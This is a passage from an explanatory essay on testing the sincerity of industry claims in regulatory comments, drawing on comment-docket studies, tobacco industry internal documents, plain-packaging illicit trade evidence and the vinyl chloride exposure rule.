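The type of claim a commenter makes is little help in judging their sincerity. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify the main concern in claims from a collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies. Industry commenters concentrated on economic costs (63 percent) and law firms on legal questions (67 percent), while labour unions raised safety more than anything else (39 percent). People tend to write about what they know and what affects them, so a company would write about costs whether it wanted a better rule or no rule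 at all.

Commenters rarely make open threats. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin coded 300 comments on 30 rules from financial regulators. Most only gave information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress.

### Check what supports the claim

The next step is to look up the sources a commenter cites and check whether each one supports the sentence it is attached to. After that, it helps to know whether independent experts reviewed the source and who paid for it.

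Finding out who paid for the evidence cited in a comment can take several checks. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* examines the evidence that tobacco companies submitted to a UK consultation on standardised cigarette packaging. The researchers looked for a funding statement in the company's submission, then in the cited document. If neither had one, they searched for financial links between the document's author and any tobacco company. *Funding of evidence included within public comments*, on US Medicare decisions about medical devices, considers both whether a manufacturer funded a study directly and whether any of the study's authors had received money from one.

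In one such check, *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2017), Hemmerich, Klein and Berman examined key comments on whether the FDA should restrict e-cigarette flavours, a question the agency had raised in a 2014 proposal. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that had not passed peer review and that had conflicts of interest. The study covers selected comments on a single issue, so it can't show that opponents of other rules do the same.

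*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, a New Zealand study of submissions on e-cigarette rules, found a similar pattern. In 57 submissions, 37 percent of the evidence that industry cited was peer-reviewed, compared with 64 percent for health organisations. A larger share of industry's sources also had links to tobacco companies, 15.5 percent compared with 4.3 percent. But 11 of industry's 18 tobacco-linked sources had passed peer review, so a reader has to check peer review and funding separately.

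### What commenters cite about AI

Tran and colleagues carried out a larger study of this kind on AI. They searched the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, for requests for comment on AI, and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Many were requests for information, which come before any proposed rule. The agencies had received 13,698 comments, and the researchers kept 2,664 after removing copies and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its work against documents they had labelled by hand.

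Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that compares comments of equal length. The model estimates about four citations for a business comment of typical length. Each figure in the last column below is that estimate multiplied by the group's ratio.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
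| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did, but not significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, judging an industry's evidence from its companies' letters alone would be misleading.

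More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and no type of commenter did so reliably more often than another. The researchers had expected businesses to do so more than others, as an earlier study had found for the food industry. Thirty-eight organisations, 5 percent of the commenters, accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. Of those 38 organisations, 13 were from civil society and 10 were businesses. It therefore makes more sense to check self-citation for each organisation than to assume it from the sector.

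Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of "information capture" through comments alone. This is the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for well-funded participants gaining control over a decision by supplying large amounts of technical information. Spangher and colleagues argue instead that, for US rulemaking in general, their data confirm Wagner's theory, because industry and law firms write mostly in the economic and legal terms that agencies have to address.

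Neither study really tests the theory, which is about how much technical material an agency has to work through. Tran and colleagues compare comments of equal length, which removes differences in volume, and they count citations, which are a poor measure of technical content. Spangher and colleagues show what each group writes about, but not whether anyone overwhelmed an agency. Tran and colleagues' narrower finding, that businesses cite fewer outside sources in AI dockets, is better supported.

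A claim with few citations can still be true. Suppose a water company writes that its new filters clog after three weeks. It has nothing to cite because its maintenance records are unpublished, but those records may be the best evidence in the docket. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Unpublished operating data could be more useful to such regulators than a list of articles.

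The regulator should ask for the records, if necessary under a promise of confidentiality. If a company refuses, its claim might still be right, but others have little reason to accept it. This matters especially in AI because companies hold much of the evidence, as Casper and colleagues pointed out. An AI developer whose comment cites little and discloses none of its own data has left out the evidence it was best placed to provide.

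### See what the agency changed

The last step is to compare the proposed rule with the final one and read the agency's reply to each major claim. This isn't possible for the menthol ban, which never became final.

Software that measures how much the text changed can mislead. If an agency changes a deadline from 30 days to 300, it adds one character and gives companies nine more months. Fan and Yao used such software to study 36 EPA rulemakings. Among the requirements that drew the most comments, it labelled 58 as merely edited. After reading the texts, the researchers reduced that number to 15. They asked whether a regulated company would behave differently under the new wording. Anyone reading a docket can ask the same question.

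Researchers disagree about how much comments influence rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, which contradicted earlier studies. Susan Webb Yackee later worked on *Participatory Inequality* (Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, agencies adopted more text from wealthier organisations.

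Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), as Tran and colleagues summarise it, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. The number of times a final rule mentions a company is therefore not a measure of that company's influence.

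Other studies report broadly similar success rates, though they measure different things. In *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. They granted more than half the requests for clearer wording but far fewer requests for substantive changes, and they rarely changed policy in response to legal objections. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed fully with 25 percent of the comments they answered and partly with another 11 percent.

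Even when an agency makes the change a company asked for, the comment may not be the reason. Fan and Yao compared 12,243 proposed requirements with the final rules. Agencies revised 69 percent of those addressed by five or more comments, and 51.5 percent of the rest. So about half would probably have changed with few comments or none. Within a single rulemaking, the researchers couldn't tell whether heavily discussed requirements changed more often than others. They found no comments on most of the revised requirements, but they may have missed some, because more than half of EPA comments consist only of an attachment and they recovered the text of just a sample.

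As Shapiro suggests, an agency may also propose more than it wants so that it can give way later. The best evidence of influence is a change that closely follows a commenter's specific request, together with an agency reply that accepts the commenter's reason.

### Influence and motive outside the docket

Companies and other interest groups can also lobby the White House budget office, which reviews major rules before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. The researchers didn't find this for public interest groups, but those groups lobbied alone in only a handful of cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*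 (2020). A company can therefore send a mild public comment and ask for much more in a meeting with the office.

Some rules have no comments to read. Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, a report for an advocacy group, found that six US science agencies skipped notice and comment for 182 of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe this as part of a broader effort to limit public participation. For such rules, an observer has to rely more on lobbying records, lawsuits and public statements.

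A comment doesn't show why a company submitted it. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted "massive comments", apparently to fill the record for later lawsuits. A company that plans to sue has good reason to include every argument and study it can find, but one that hopes to persuade the agency may do the same, and many want to keep both options open. Learning whether a company believed what it wrote requires evidence from outside the docket, such as internal documents like the tobacco industry's.

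## Compare public objections with private knowledge: tobacco

One way to judge whether a company believes its own docket comment is to compare it with what the company has told its staff, investors and allies about the same subject.

Suppose a delivery firm tells a town council that every speed hump will delay an ambulance by ten seconds, while its fleet manager has told the drivers that a hump delays a van by about two. The difference gives the council a good reason to ask where the ten seconds came from, though that figure could still be right, because an ambulance may carry a patient who can't be jolted. If the two figures had matched, the firm would probably have been sincere, but it could still have been wrong.

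Outsiders can rarely compare a company's public objections with what it knew privately, because companies keep their memos confidential. Tobacco is the best-documented exception. US litigation opened the industry's files, and research on them began to appear in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted more than 800 publications based on the files by 2016.

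### The Frank Statement

In the early 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Most of the large American cigarette makers responded on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The companies thus endorsed a broad goal but denied that there was a problem for any rule to solve.

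A year earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published cancer research for his employer. He concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His review shows that the evidence had reached the company, but it doesn't show that the board shared his view, and some independent scientists still had doubts in 1954.

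The case against the companies rests more on what they did in the following decades. *Harmful Marketing* describes the research committee and the Tobacco Institute, both set up by the industry, as meant to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful. The internal files later showed that the industry had known its products caused cancer and addiction. Doubts that were defensible in 1954 became much harder to defend as the companies learned more.

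### Youth smoking prevention programmes

From the 1980s, tobacco companies, often in partnership with governments, paid for programmes that discouraged young people from smoking. Here the companies endorsed a narrow goal, and anyone could measure progress towards it.

*It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of Philip Morris's later efforts to help smokers quit, summarises research on the purpose of the youth programmes. The programmes improved the industry's image, won it allies among policymakers, helped it prevent or delay tobacco control laws, and gave its lawyers a defence in court. They also directed money away from campaigns that confronted the industry and towards campaigns it could partner with.

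The tobacco industry ran one campaign that it said would help parents keep their children from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and got doctors and legislators to endorse it. Its purpose was to reassure politicians that they didn't need to regulate, and the industry never meant it to reach parents.

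*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, as evidence that tobacco companies also knew their voluntary marketing codes were ineffective. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

The results that the companies chose to measure also indicate their aims. Document research summarised in *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* found that they tracked "media hits" and the effect on their corporate image, but never evaluated whether fewer young people smoked. Ulucanlar and colleagues report that the Tobacco Institute decided against studying how children saw smoking because it doubted that it would get the results it wanted. If the companies had wanted to reduce youth smoking, they would have measured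 it. Regulators can ask which results the managers of any voluntary programme have to report to their superiors.

Outside researchers did measure the effects. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young Americans over time and asked which of two national campaigns they remembered. Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke", and the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, had run "truth" since 2000.

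Those who remembered the "truth" campaign agreed more with anti-smoking beliefs and were less likely to intend to smoke or to start. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but in the group as a whole, remembering that campaign was not significantly associated with beliefs or with starting to smoke.

This is weak evidence that the Philip Morris advertisements did harm, because teenagers who were already thinking about smoking may have paid more attention to them. One of the four researchers also worked for the foundation behind "truth". There is stronger evidence that the industry's programmes didn't help. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that they either had no effect or increased youth smoking.

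Many sincere prevention campaigns also fail, so failure alone is weak evidence of motive. The case against the tobacco companies is strong because they recorded another purpose in their files and avoided finding out whether the programmes worked.

Other internal documents are less incriminating than they look. In 1999 Philip Morris began PM21, a corporate responsibility programme that advertised the company's donations to causes such as the arts and the fight against domestic abuse. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes the company's confidential description of PM21 as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". Most large companies' public relations departments have probably written something similar. The description would be damaging only if the company had said in public that the programme had nothing to do with its image.

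### The Policy Dystopia Model

Ulucanlar and colleagues built the Policy Dystopia Model from research of this kind, starting with two systematic reviews of the industry's political activity. One review found 2,678 sources on tobacco taxes and kept 46, and the other found 1,754 on marketing rules and kept 48. The model draws on 45 of the tax papers and 24 of the marketing papers, for a total of 65 because four papers appeared in both groups.

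One researcher divided each paper into its smallest meaningful ideas and labelled each one as an argument or a technique. Arguments are what the industry says about a policy, and techniques are what it does to spread those arguments and get the outcome it wants. The team then grouped similar ideas into categories and revised the categories as new papers came in.

Together, the industry's arguments form a story in which a policy's costs are large and fall on everyone, while its benefits are small, doubtful or go to the wrong people, such as smugglers. The industry tells this story in several voices. The table gives some of the arguments, the voice the researchers associated with each, and the number of papers in which they found the argument.

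| Argument | Voice | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government is unreasonable or unaccountable | Concerned citizen or ethicist | 21 |
| The policy hits the poor hardest | Social reformer | 15 |
| The policy will increase illicit trade | Law enforcer | 14 |
| The economy will lose sales and jobs | Economist | 10 |
| The policy will be counterproductive | Public health analyst | 9 |
| There is not enough good evidence | Scientist | 6 |
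| Compliance will cost companies a lot | Business owner | 3 |

The numbers partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Even so, the papers seldom record tobacco companies complaining about their own compliance costs. The companies talked more about harm to shopkeepers, farmers, taxpayers and the poor. Industry commenters in US dockets generally write about economic costs more than anything else, so it is unusual for a company to barely mention its own.

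The main techniques in the model are building coalitions, managing information and getting directly involved in policymaking. The researchers found more than 50 alliances with groups that had no business interest in tobacco, including trade unions, women's groups and organisations representing ethnic minorities. The industry most often recruited allies by paying them. In 1983 the Tobacco Institute set up a committee so that unions could cooperate with the industry without dealing directly with tobacco companies.

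R.J. Reynolds created an anti-smuggling front group and also a company, Northern Brands International, that maintained its smuggling networks in Canada. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed. The companies had information about the illicit market that the government badly needed.

The files also show that British American Tobacco privately doubted arguments it planned to use in public. In a document about international trade law, its staff wrote that the arguments were "sometimes not conclusive in themselves" but should still be used to lobby governments. This is better evidence for judging sincerity than documents about public relations, because the private doubt and the public argument concern the same claim.

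The model describes how the industry argues but not how often its predictions are right, so each prediction still needs its own test.

### The plain packaging prediction

Plain packaging rules require every brand to use the same drab pack, with large health warnings and the brand's name in standard type. Australia was the first country to impose them, in 2012. Tobacco companies predicted that illicit trade would grow, because plain packs would be easier to counterfeit, buyers would struggle to recognise fakes, and fully branded illegal packs would look more attractive.

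Four companies made this prediction to the UK government in 2012. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* examined 74 sources that they cited on illicit trade and economic effects. Only 42 were about packaging, and 32 of those had financial links to the industry. None of the industry-linked sources had passed peer review. The companies disclosed the link in 3 of 35 cases, and in two of those, Japan Tobacco International was the author. In another case, the company quoted the "expert opinion" of two professors that plain packaging would worsen illicit trade, without disclosing that it had commissioned their report.

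Leaked plans from Philip Morris International show that it intended to spread the prediction widely, with third parties in a central role. The plans don't show whether the company's analysts believed the prediction, so the best remaining test is to compare it with what happened.

**Australia, the first years.** Scollo, Zacher and colleagues (2015) surveyed smokers by telephone from six months before plain packs arrived until 15 months after. *Introduction of standardised packaging and availability of illicit cigarettes* (Laverty, Millett and colleagues, 2020) reports that academic research from this period found no evidence of an increase in illicit trade. Tobacco Tactics' *Plain Packaging* reports that Australian customs officials told a British review they had seen no significant effect on smuggling and had found only one shipment of smuggled cigarettes in plain packs.

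Jones, Best and Moodie (2025), in *No Change in Illicit Tobacco Use Following the Introduction of Standardised Packaging?*, asked the same group of people in the UK four times between 2016 and 2022 whether they had recently bought tobacco that might be smuggled or fake, or that lacked the right health warnings. Among those who smoked, 13.2 percent said yes before plain packs were introduced, 13.1 percent in 2017, 11.4 percent in 2019 and 11.2 percent in 2022. Buyers mostly said they chose such tobacco because it was cheap and easy to get, and few mentioned attractive packs.

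About half the original participants had left the survey by 2022, but the results were similar among those who answered all four times. A harder problem is that people who buy a convincing fake may not know it is fake, as the industry had predicted.

Laverty and colleagues used surveys from 2015 and 2018 that asked people whether anyone had ever offered them black market cigarettes. In the UK, France and Ireland, which introduced plain packs, the share who said yes fell from 19.8 to 18.1 percent. In the other 25 EU countries, it fell from 19.6 to 17.0 percent. After adjusting for differences such as cigarette prices, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Their estimate for the effect of plain packs ranged from a 20 percent fall in the odds of more frequent offers to a 7 percent rise, so a small increase remains possible. Answers to a question about whether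 people had "ever" received an offer also change slowly, because someone who received one in 2010 should say yes in both surveys.

Each study has different weaknesses, but none found the predicted increase. The prediction was probably wrong, at least for the first several years.

Australia's illicit tobacco market did grow enormously later. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated total tobacco use from a chemical in sewage, then subtracted legal sales as given in an industry-funded report. By its estimate, the illicit share of tobacco rose from about 9 percent in 2017 to 33 percent in 2023. The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) put the share at 50 to 60 percent in 2024–25. According to AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*, a later Australian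 Bureau of Statistics estimate, which includes vapes, found that the black market supplied 80 percent of nicotine in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2017.

The timing of the rise in illicit tobacco suggests that plain packaging wasn't the main cause, though a comparison of only 2012 and 2025 might seem to prove the tobacco companies right. Wang and colleagues estimate that the illicit share was still about 9 percent five years after plain packs arrived. Between 2017 and 2023 the packs stayed plain, but the tax on a cigarette rose from A$0.70 to A$1.24. By September 2025 it was about A$1.50, so a smuggler avoided roughly A$30 of tax on every pack of 20. The Commissioner lists price differences, easy access, efficient smuggling networks and weak penalties among the causes, but not packaging. None of these figures rules out a small contribution from packaging.

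The tobacco industry has also long predicted that high taxes would increase illicit trade, and evidence from Australia supports this. Public health researchers Wang and colleagues write that high taxes appear to have led to the growth of the illicit market there. They also found that tobacco use kept falling until 2023, so the taxes may still have been worthwhile over that period. The industry's argument about illicit trade was therefore probably wrong about packs but at least partly right about taxes, and a regulator who had learned to dismiss it automatically would have overlooked the risk from taxes.

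### A smoke-free future and the generational sales ban

Tobacco companies now claim more ambitious goals than the signatories of the Frank Statement did. Philip Morris International says it wants to "unsmoke the world", and British American Tobacco promises "a better tomorrow". *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) compares these slogans with the companies' conduct in New Zealand. In 2022 the country passed a law to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes, sharply reduce the number of shops selling tobacco, and end sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands strongly opposed it. Philip Morris used a loophole to launch a new low-priced smoked tobacco product. A new government repealed the measures in February 2024. It used some of the same arguments as the companies, though this doesn't prove it got the arguments from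 them.

In late 2023 the UK government proposed a similar generational sales ban, which would stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born after 31 December 2008. Matthes, Legg and colleagues at the University of Bath studied the industry's response in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* (2025), analysing 43 submissions from 33 companies and organisations. Four of the 33 were multinational tobacco companies, and ten more had current links to them.

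All 14 opposed the ban, but three of the four multinationals said they supported the government's goal of a smoke-free country by 2030 (a smoking rate below 5 percent). They and their allies argued that the ban lacked evidence, would increase illicit trade and would expose shop workers to violence. As alternatives, all four wanted to exempt heated tobacco products, and three proposed raising the minimum age from 18 to 21.

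Companies that sold only vapes and similar products, and had no current links to the multinationals, either supported the ban or didn't mention it, but they opposed limits on the flavours, packaging or display of their own products. Companies' positions closely matched what they sold. We would expect this from cynical companies, but also from sincere ones whose interests shape what they find convincing.

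Imperial Brands's submission (2024) shows how an outsider can test such a position without seeing internal files. The company supported the 2030 goal but called the ban "unworkable and unenforceable". It said there was no evidence that the ban would reduce smoking, but called a minimum age of 21 a "proven" alternative that would keep hundreds of thousands of young people from ever trying a cigarette.

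These two claims are hard to reconcile. The ban would begin in January 2027, when the oldest people it covered turned 18. Over the next three years, it would gradually raise the minimum age from 18 to 21. If a minimum age of 21 works, the ban should work in much the same way until 2030. After that the policies would differ, and Imperial could fairly say that no country had tried banning sales to people in their thirties because of their year of birth.

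Some of Imperial's other points are stronger. Raising the age to 21 immediately would protect people aged 18 to 20 sooner, which matters for a 2030 target. The government's assessment also relied on a New Zealand model that assumed full compliance, which is unrealistic when a large illicit market already exists. But Imperial's main example of failure was South Africa's ban during the Covid pandemic, when 93 percent of smokers still bought tobacco. That ban suddenly cut off every adult smoker, whereas the British ban would let everyone who could already legally buy tobacco continue to do so.

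The alternative would suit Imperial because it would let the company sell cigarettes in Britain indefinitely. But it would probably have some effect, since a 1986 planning draft at Philip Morris warned that a minimum age of 21 could "gut" its young adult market in the United States.

Allen Gallagher, one of the researchers, goes further in a University of Bath summary, arguing that a truly transformed industry would not oppose regulations designed to save smokers' lives. That conclusion is too strong, since a company could want fewer smokers and still believe that this ban would fail. The submissions and the slogans are both public statements, so comparing them can reveal inconsistencies but not private beliefs. Internal targets for cigarette sales in Britain in 2030 would be much better evidence of whether the companies expect, or want, the goal to be met.

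### What can stand in for internal files

Few industries will ever have to open their archives as tobacco companies did. For other industries, an observer has to work with partial substitutes.

**Securities filings and statements to investors.** Listed companies have to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. Suppose a manufacturer tells a regulator that a rule would force it to close two factories, but tells investors that it expects no material effect on its business. The regulator should ask it to explain the difference. A warning in a filing is weaker evidence that a rule would do harm, because lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of.

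General statements to investors are rarely conclusive. In *Chair's Statement* in 2025, Imperial's chair, Thérèse Esperdy, reported another year of "strong operational delivery" in tobacco and in the company's newer products. This shows that tobacco is still central to the business, but it doesn't contradict Imperial's support for a smoke-free Britain, because the company sells tobacco in many countries.

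**Leaks and whistleblowers.** A leaked draft can show what a company planned to say and who would say it, as the Philip Morris International plans did, but whoever leaks it chooses what to leave out. Whistleblowers can explain what a document meant to the people who wrote it, but they may have seen only one department and may have a grievance against the company. Their accounts are more useful when they name documents, meetings and dates that others can check.

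**Statements in other countries.** A company that says a requirement is impossible in one country may already comply with it in another. It may also oppose a law in one country and then praise it in another. In the UK, some opponents of the generational ban cited New Zealand as a model for exempting heated tobacco, although British American Tobacco and Imperial had opposed New Zealand's law as a whole. These positions are compatible, since a company can dislike a law and still prefer one of its exemptions.

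**Records held by governments.** The Bath researchers obtained the consultation responses through a journalist's freedom of information request. The journalist asked for responses from only 13 organisations, to make the health department less likely to refuse because of the cost. A request this narrow can miss whole groups. For example, the responses from specialist cigar firms and most retailers were not among those released.

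### When a mismatch is innocent

People in large organisations disagree. A company's engineers may think they can meet a standard in two years, while its lawyers, who have to plan for delays and lawsuits, tell the regulator it will take five. Both may be sincere. An observer should find out who wrote the private document, whether the people who made the public statement had read it, and whether anyone with authority accepted it. A junior chemist's warning shows that someone in the company knew of a danger, but it takes evidence such as minutes of a board discussion of the warning to show that the people in charge knew too.

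Knowledge and circumstances also change. Philip Morris's 1986 fears about a minimum age of 21 don't show that a tobacco company was lying when it supported that age limit in 2024. Companies now sell vapes and heated tobacco, and far fewer teenagers smoke. A private statement can show that a company misled a regulator only if it was made before the public one, or at about the same time, and the company had no good reason to change its mind in between.

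The two statements also have to be about the same thing. A sales manager may tell staff that a new filter "removes everything" while an engineer tells an agency that the same filter removes 92 percent of one chemical. The engineer's number is the one to use, because the sales manager was trying to motivate a team.

The quickest check is often to show the company both statements and ask it to explain the difference. If its engineers and lawyers used different assumptions, the company should be able to produce both sets, and the regulator can test each assumption.

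## Check feasibility forecasts against results: chemicals

Anyone can check a forecast once the rule has taken effect, even without access to a company's files. If an industry says it cannot meet a limit and then meets it, the forecast was wrong. A record of past forecasts and their results gives a regulator a starting point for judging the next one. Much of that record concerns chemicals and workplace hazards, and vinyl chloride is one of the best-known cases.

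### What the industry knew about vinyl chloride

Manufacturers use vinyl chloride, a gas, to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In 1974 about 1,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas, and about 5,000 in plants that turned it into PVC resin. At many resin plants, workers cleaned the reactors by climbing inside and chipping residue off the walls, which exposed them to high concentrations of the gas.

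Tom Clark (1975), a retired Supreme Court justice, lists the earlier warnings in his court ruling on the government's exposure limit, *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*. In 1958 and 1959, scientists at Dow Chemical found liver irregularities in rats and rabbits that breathed 100 parts per million (ppm) of the gas. Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept its ceiling of 500 ppm. The industry's trade association later asked University of Michigan researchers to study bone damage in workers' fingertips. In 1970 they also recommended 50 ppm, but the companies did nothing.

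In January 1973 the companies learned that European experiments had found liver and kidney tumours in rats exposed to 250 ppm. European producers had shared the results in confidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975). The US government's institute for research on workplace health did not hear of the results until July.

Workers at a B. F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, were dying of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck at most 30 Americans a year. The plant's doctor noticed that three of the dead had worked in the same building complex, and Goodrich told the government in January 1974. By May, companies had reported 13 deaths.

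The delay gave officials good reason to distrust the companies' health claims, but less reason to distrust their engineering claims, which officials could partly check by measuring the air in the plants.

### The proposal and the industry's answer

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April 1974. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported angiosarcoma in mice at that level. In May, OSHA proposed a permanent limit of "no detectable level", as measured by instruments sensitive to about 1 ppm.

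Companies and their associations said they could not comply. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, an advocacy group's collection of industry warnings, quotes the Manufacturing Chemists' Association as calling any level below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet". At a hearing in July, a representative of Hooker Chemical said its technical experts firmly believed its plants could not operate under the proposal. He predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

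The largest numbers came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that the Society of the Plastics Industry had hired. A trade magazine article, *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (1974), reports the firm's estimate that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. But the firm assumed that every PVC resin plant in the United States would shut immediately, which was the point in dispute. If the chance of that had been 1 percent, the expected loss would have been 17,000 to 22,000 jobs. To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to know what event it assumes and how likely that event is.

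The tyre maker Goodyear gave OSHA much better evidence, submitting measurements from its two PVC plants at Niagara Falls, New York, and Plaquemine, Louisiana. By mid-1974 workers' average exposure was about 9 ppm at Niagara Falls and 7 ppm at Plaquemine. Goodyear estimated that three Niagara Falls workers who had died of angiosarcoma had breathed an average of 360 to 450 ppm for 14 to 23 years.

Goodyear said it would have to close both plants if OSHA imposed the "no detectable" level. It endorsed the plastics association's alternative, which would have limited average exposure over a shift to 25 ppm in the first year and 10 ppm in the third. At Plaquemine, the company had taken 45 full-shift samples from its workers, so a reader can compare them with each limit:

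| Limit on average exposure | Plaquemine samples above it |
| --- | --- |
| 25 ppm, which Goodyear supported for the first year | 1 of 45 |
| 10 ppm, which it supported for the third year | 10 of 45 |
| 1 ppm, which OSHA eventually chose | 41 of 45 |

The plant therefore almost met the first-year average before any permanent rule existed. The alternative also capped short peaks. That cap would have been harder to meet, since spot checks at Plaquemine had found concentrations as high as 159 ppm. But the table supports Goodyear's claim that a limit near 1 ppm would require a large change.

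Goodyear said that reaching 10 ppm would take technology that did not yet exist, but it was confident that engineers could develop it. It doubted that they could do the same for the "no detectable" level in existing plants. This distinction may have been an honest engineering judgement, but it also shows that even Goodyear did not consider a lack of existing technology a sufficient reason to reject a limit.

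An independent consultant hired by the Labor Department, Foster D. Snell, also doubted that strict limits were feasible. Snell concluded that engineering controls became uncertain or infeasible below 2 to 5 ppm in plants making vinyl chloride and below 10 to 15 ppm in PVC plants. Snell forecast that the price of vinyl chloride would rise 4 percent, from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, if plants had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, but 72 percent, to 12.71 cents, at the "no detectable" level. Much of Snell's information came from surveying the industry and visiting its plants, so the study was not a fully independent second opinion.

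### A rule that forces new technology

On 1 October 1974 OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, and allowed short peaks of up to 5 ppm. Companies had to reduce exposure as far as feasible through engineering and better working practices, and supply respirators where those measures were not enough.

OSHA claimed less than its opponents implied. It agreed that plants would not soon reach 1 ppm for every job, but believed they could eventually do so for most jobs most of the time. No company had yet installed all the available controls, so every forecast, including OSHA's, was partly a guess. Goodrich provided one piece of evidence in the agency's favour by cutting average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within a few months.

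The companies sued, arguing among other things that the limit was infeasible and that the medical evidence did not justify it. Clark rejected all their claims in January 1975, writing that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He pointed out that the industry had also predicted that it could not meet the emergency limit, and had then made large improvements in weeks. He ruled that the agency could require companies to improve existing technology or develop new technology. A rule that demands better performance than existing equipment can deliver is called technology-forcing.

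The ruling depended only partly on future inventions, because companies could use respirators where engineering fell short and could ask OSHA to amend the rule if they proved unable to comply. Even so, the Environmental Law Reporter, which said the medical evidence amply supported the limit, described the court's brief examination of feasibility as disturbing. That criticism was fair, because the court ruled before anyone knew whether the plants could meet the limit, and its confidence in the industry was not evidence that they could.

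### What happened in the plants

In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, compared the forecasts with the results. It found that the main companies complied in about 18 months, although the rule allowed up to seven years for the engineering changes.

The companies mostly used methods discussed during the rulemaking. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, changed the reactors and automated manual work. Within a year of the rule, a new process for stripping leftover gas from the resin was also on the market. It lowered exposure and made production more efficient. Companies that developed new processes earned money by licensing them.

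OSHA's consultant had forecast a total cost of about $1 billion. A later survey of the industry put actual spending at $228–278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but the office found little sign of financial strain or of shortages for customers.

Jerome Heckman, the plastics association's lawyer, disputed the lesson critics drew from this. In *Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980* (Heckman, 1981), he argued that two late changes saved the industry. OSHA replaced "no detectable level" with 1 ppm and let workers use light cartridge masks where the proposal would have required breathing equipment with long air hoses. Without these changes, he wrote, the industry might have had to shut down as it had predicted.

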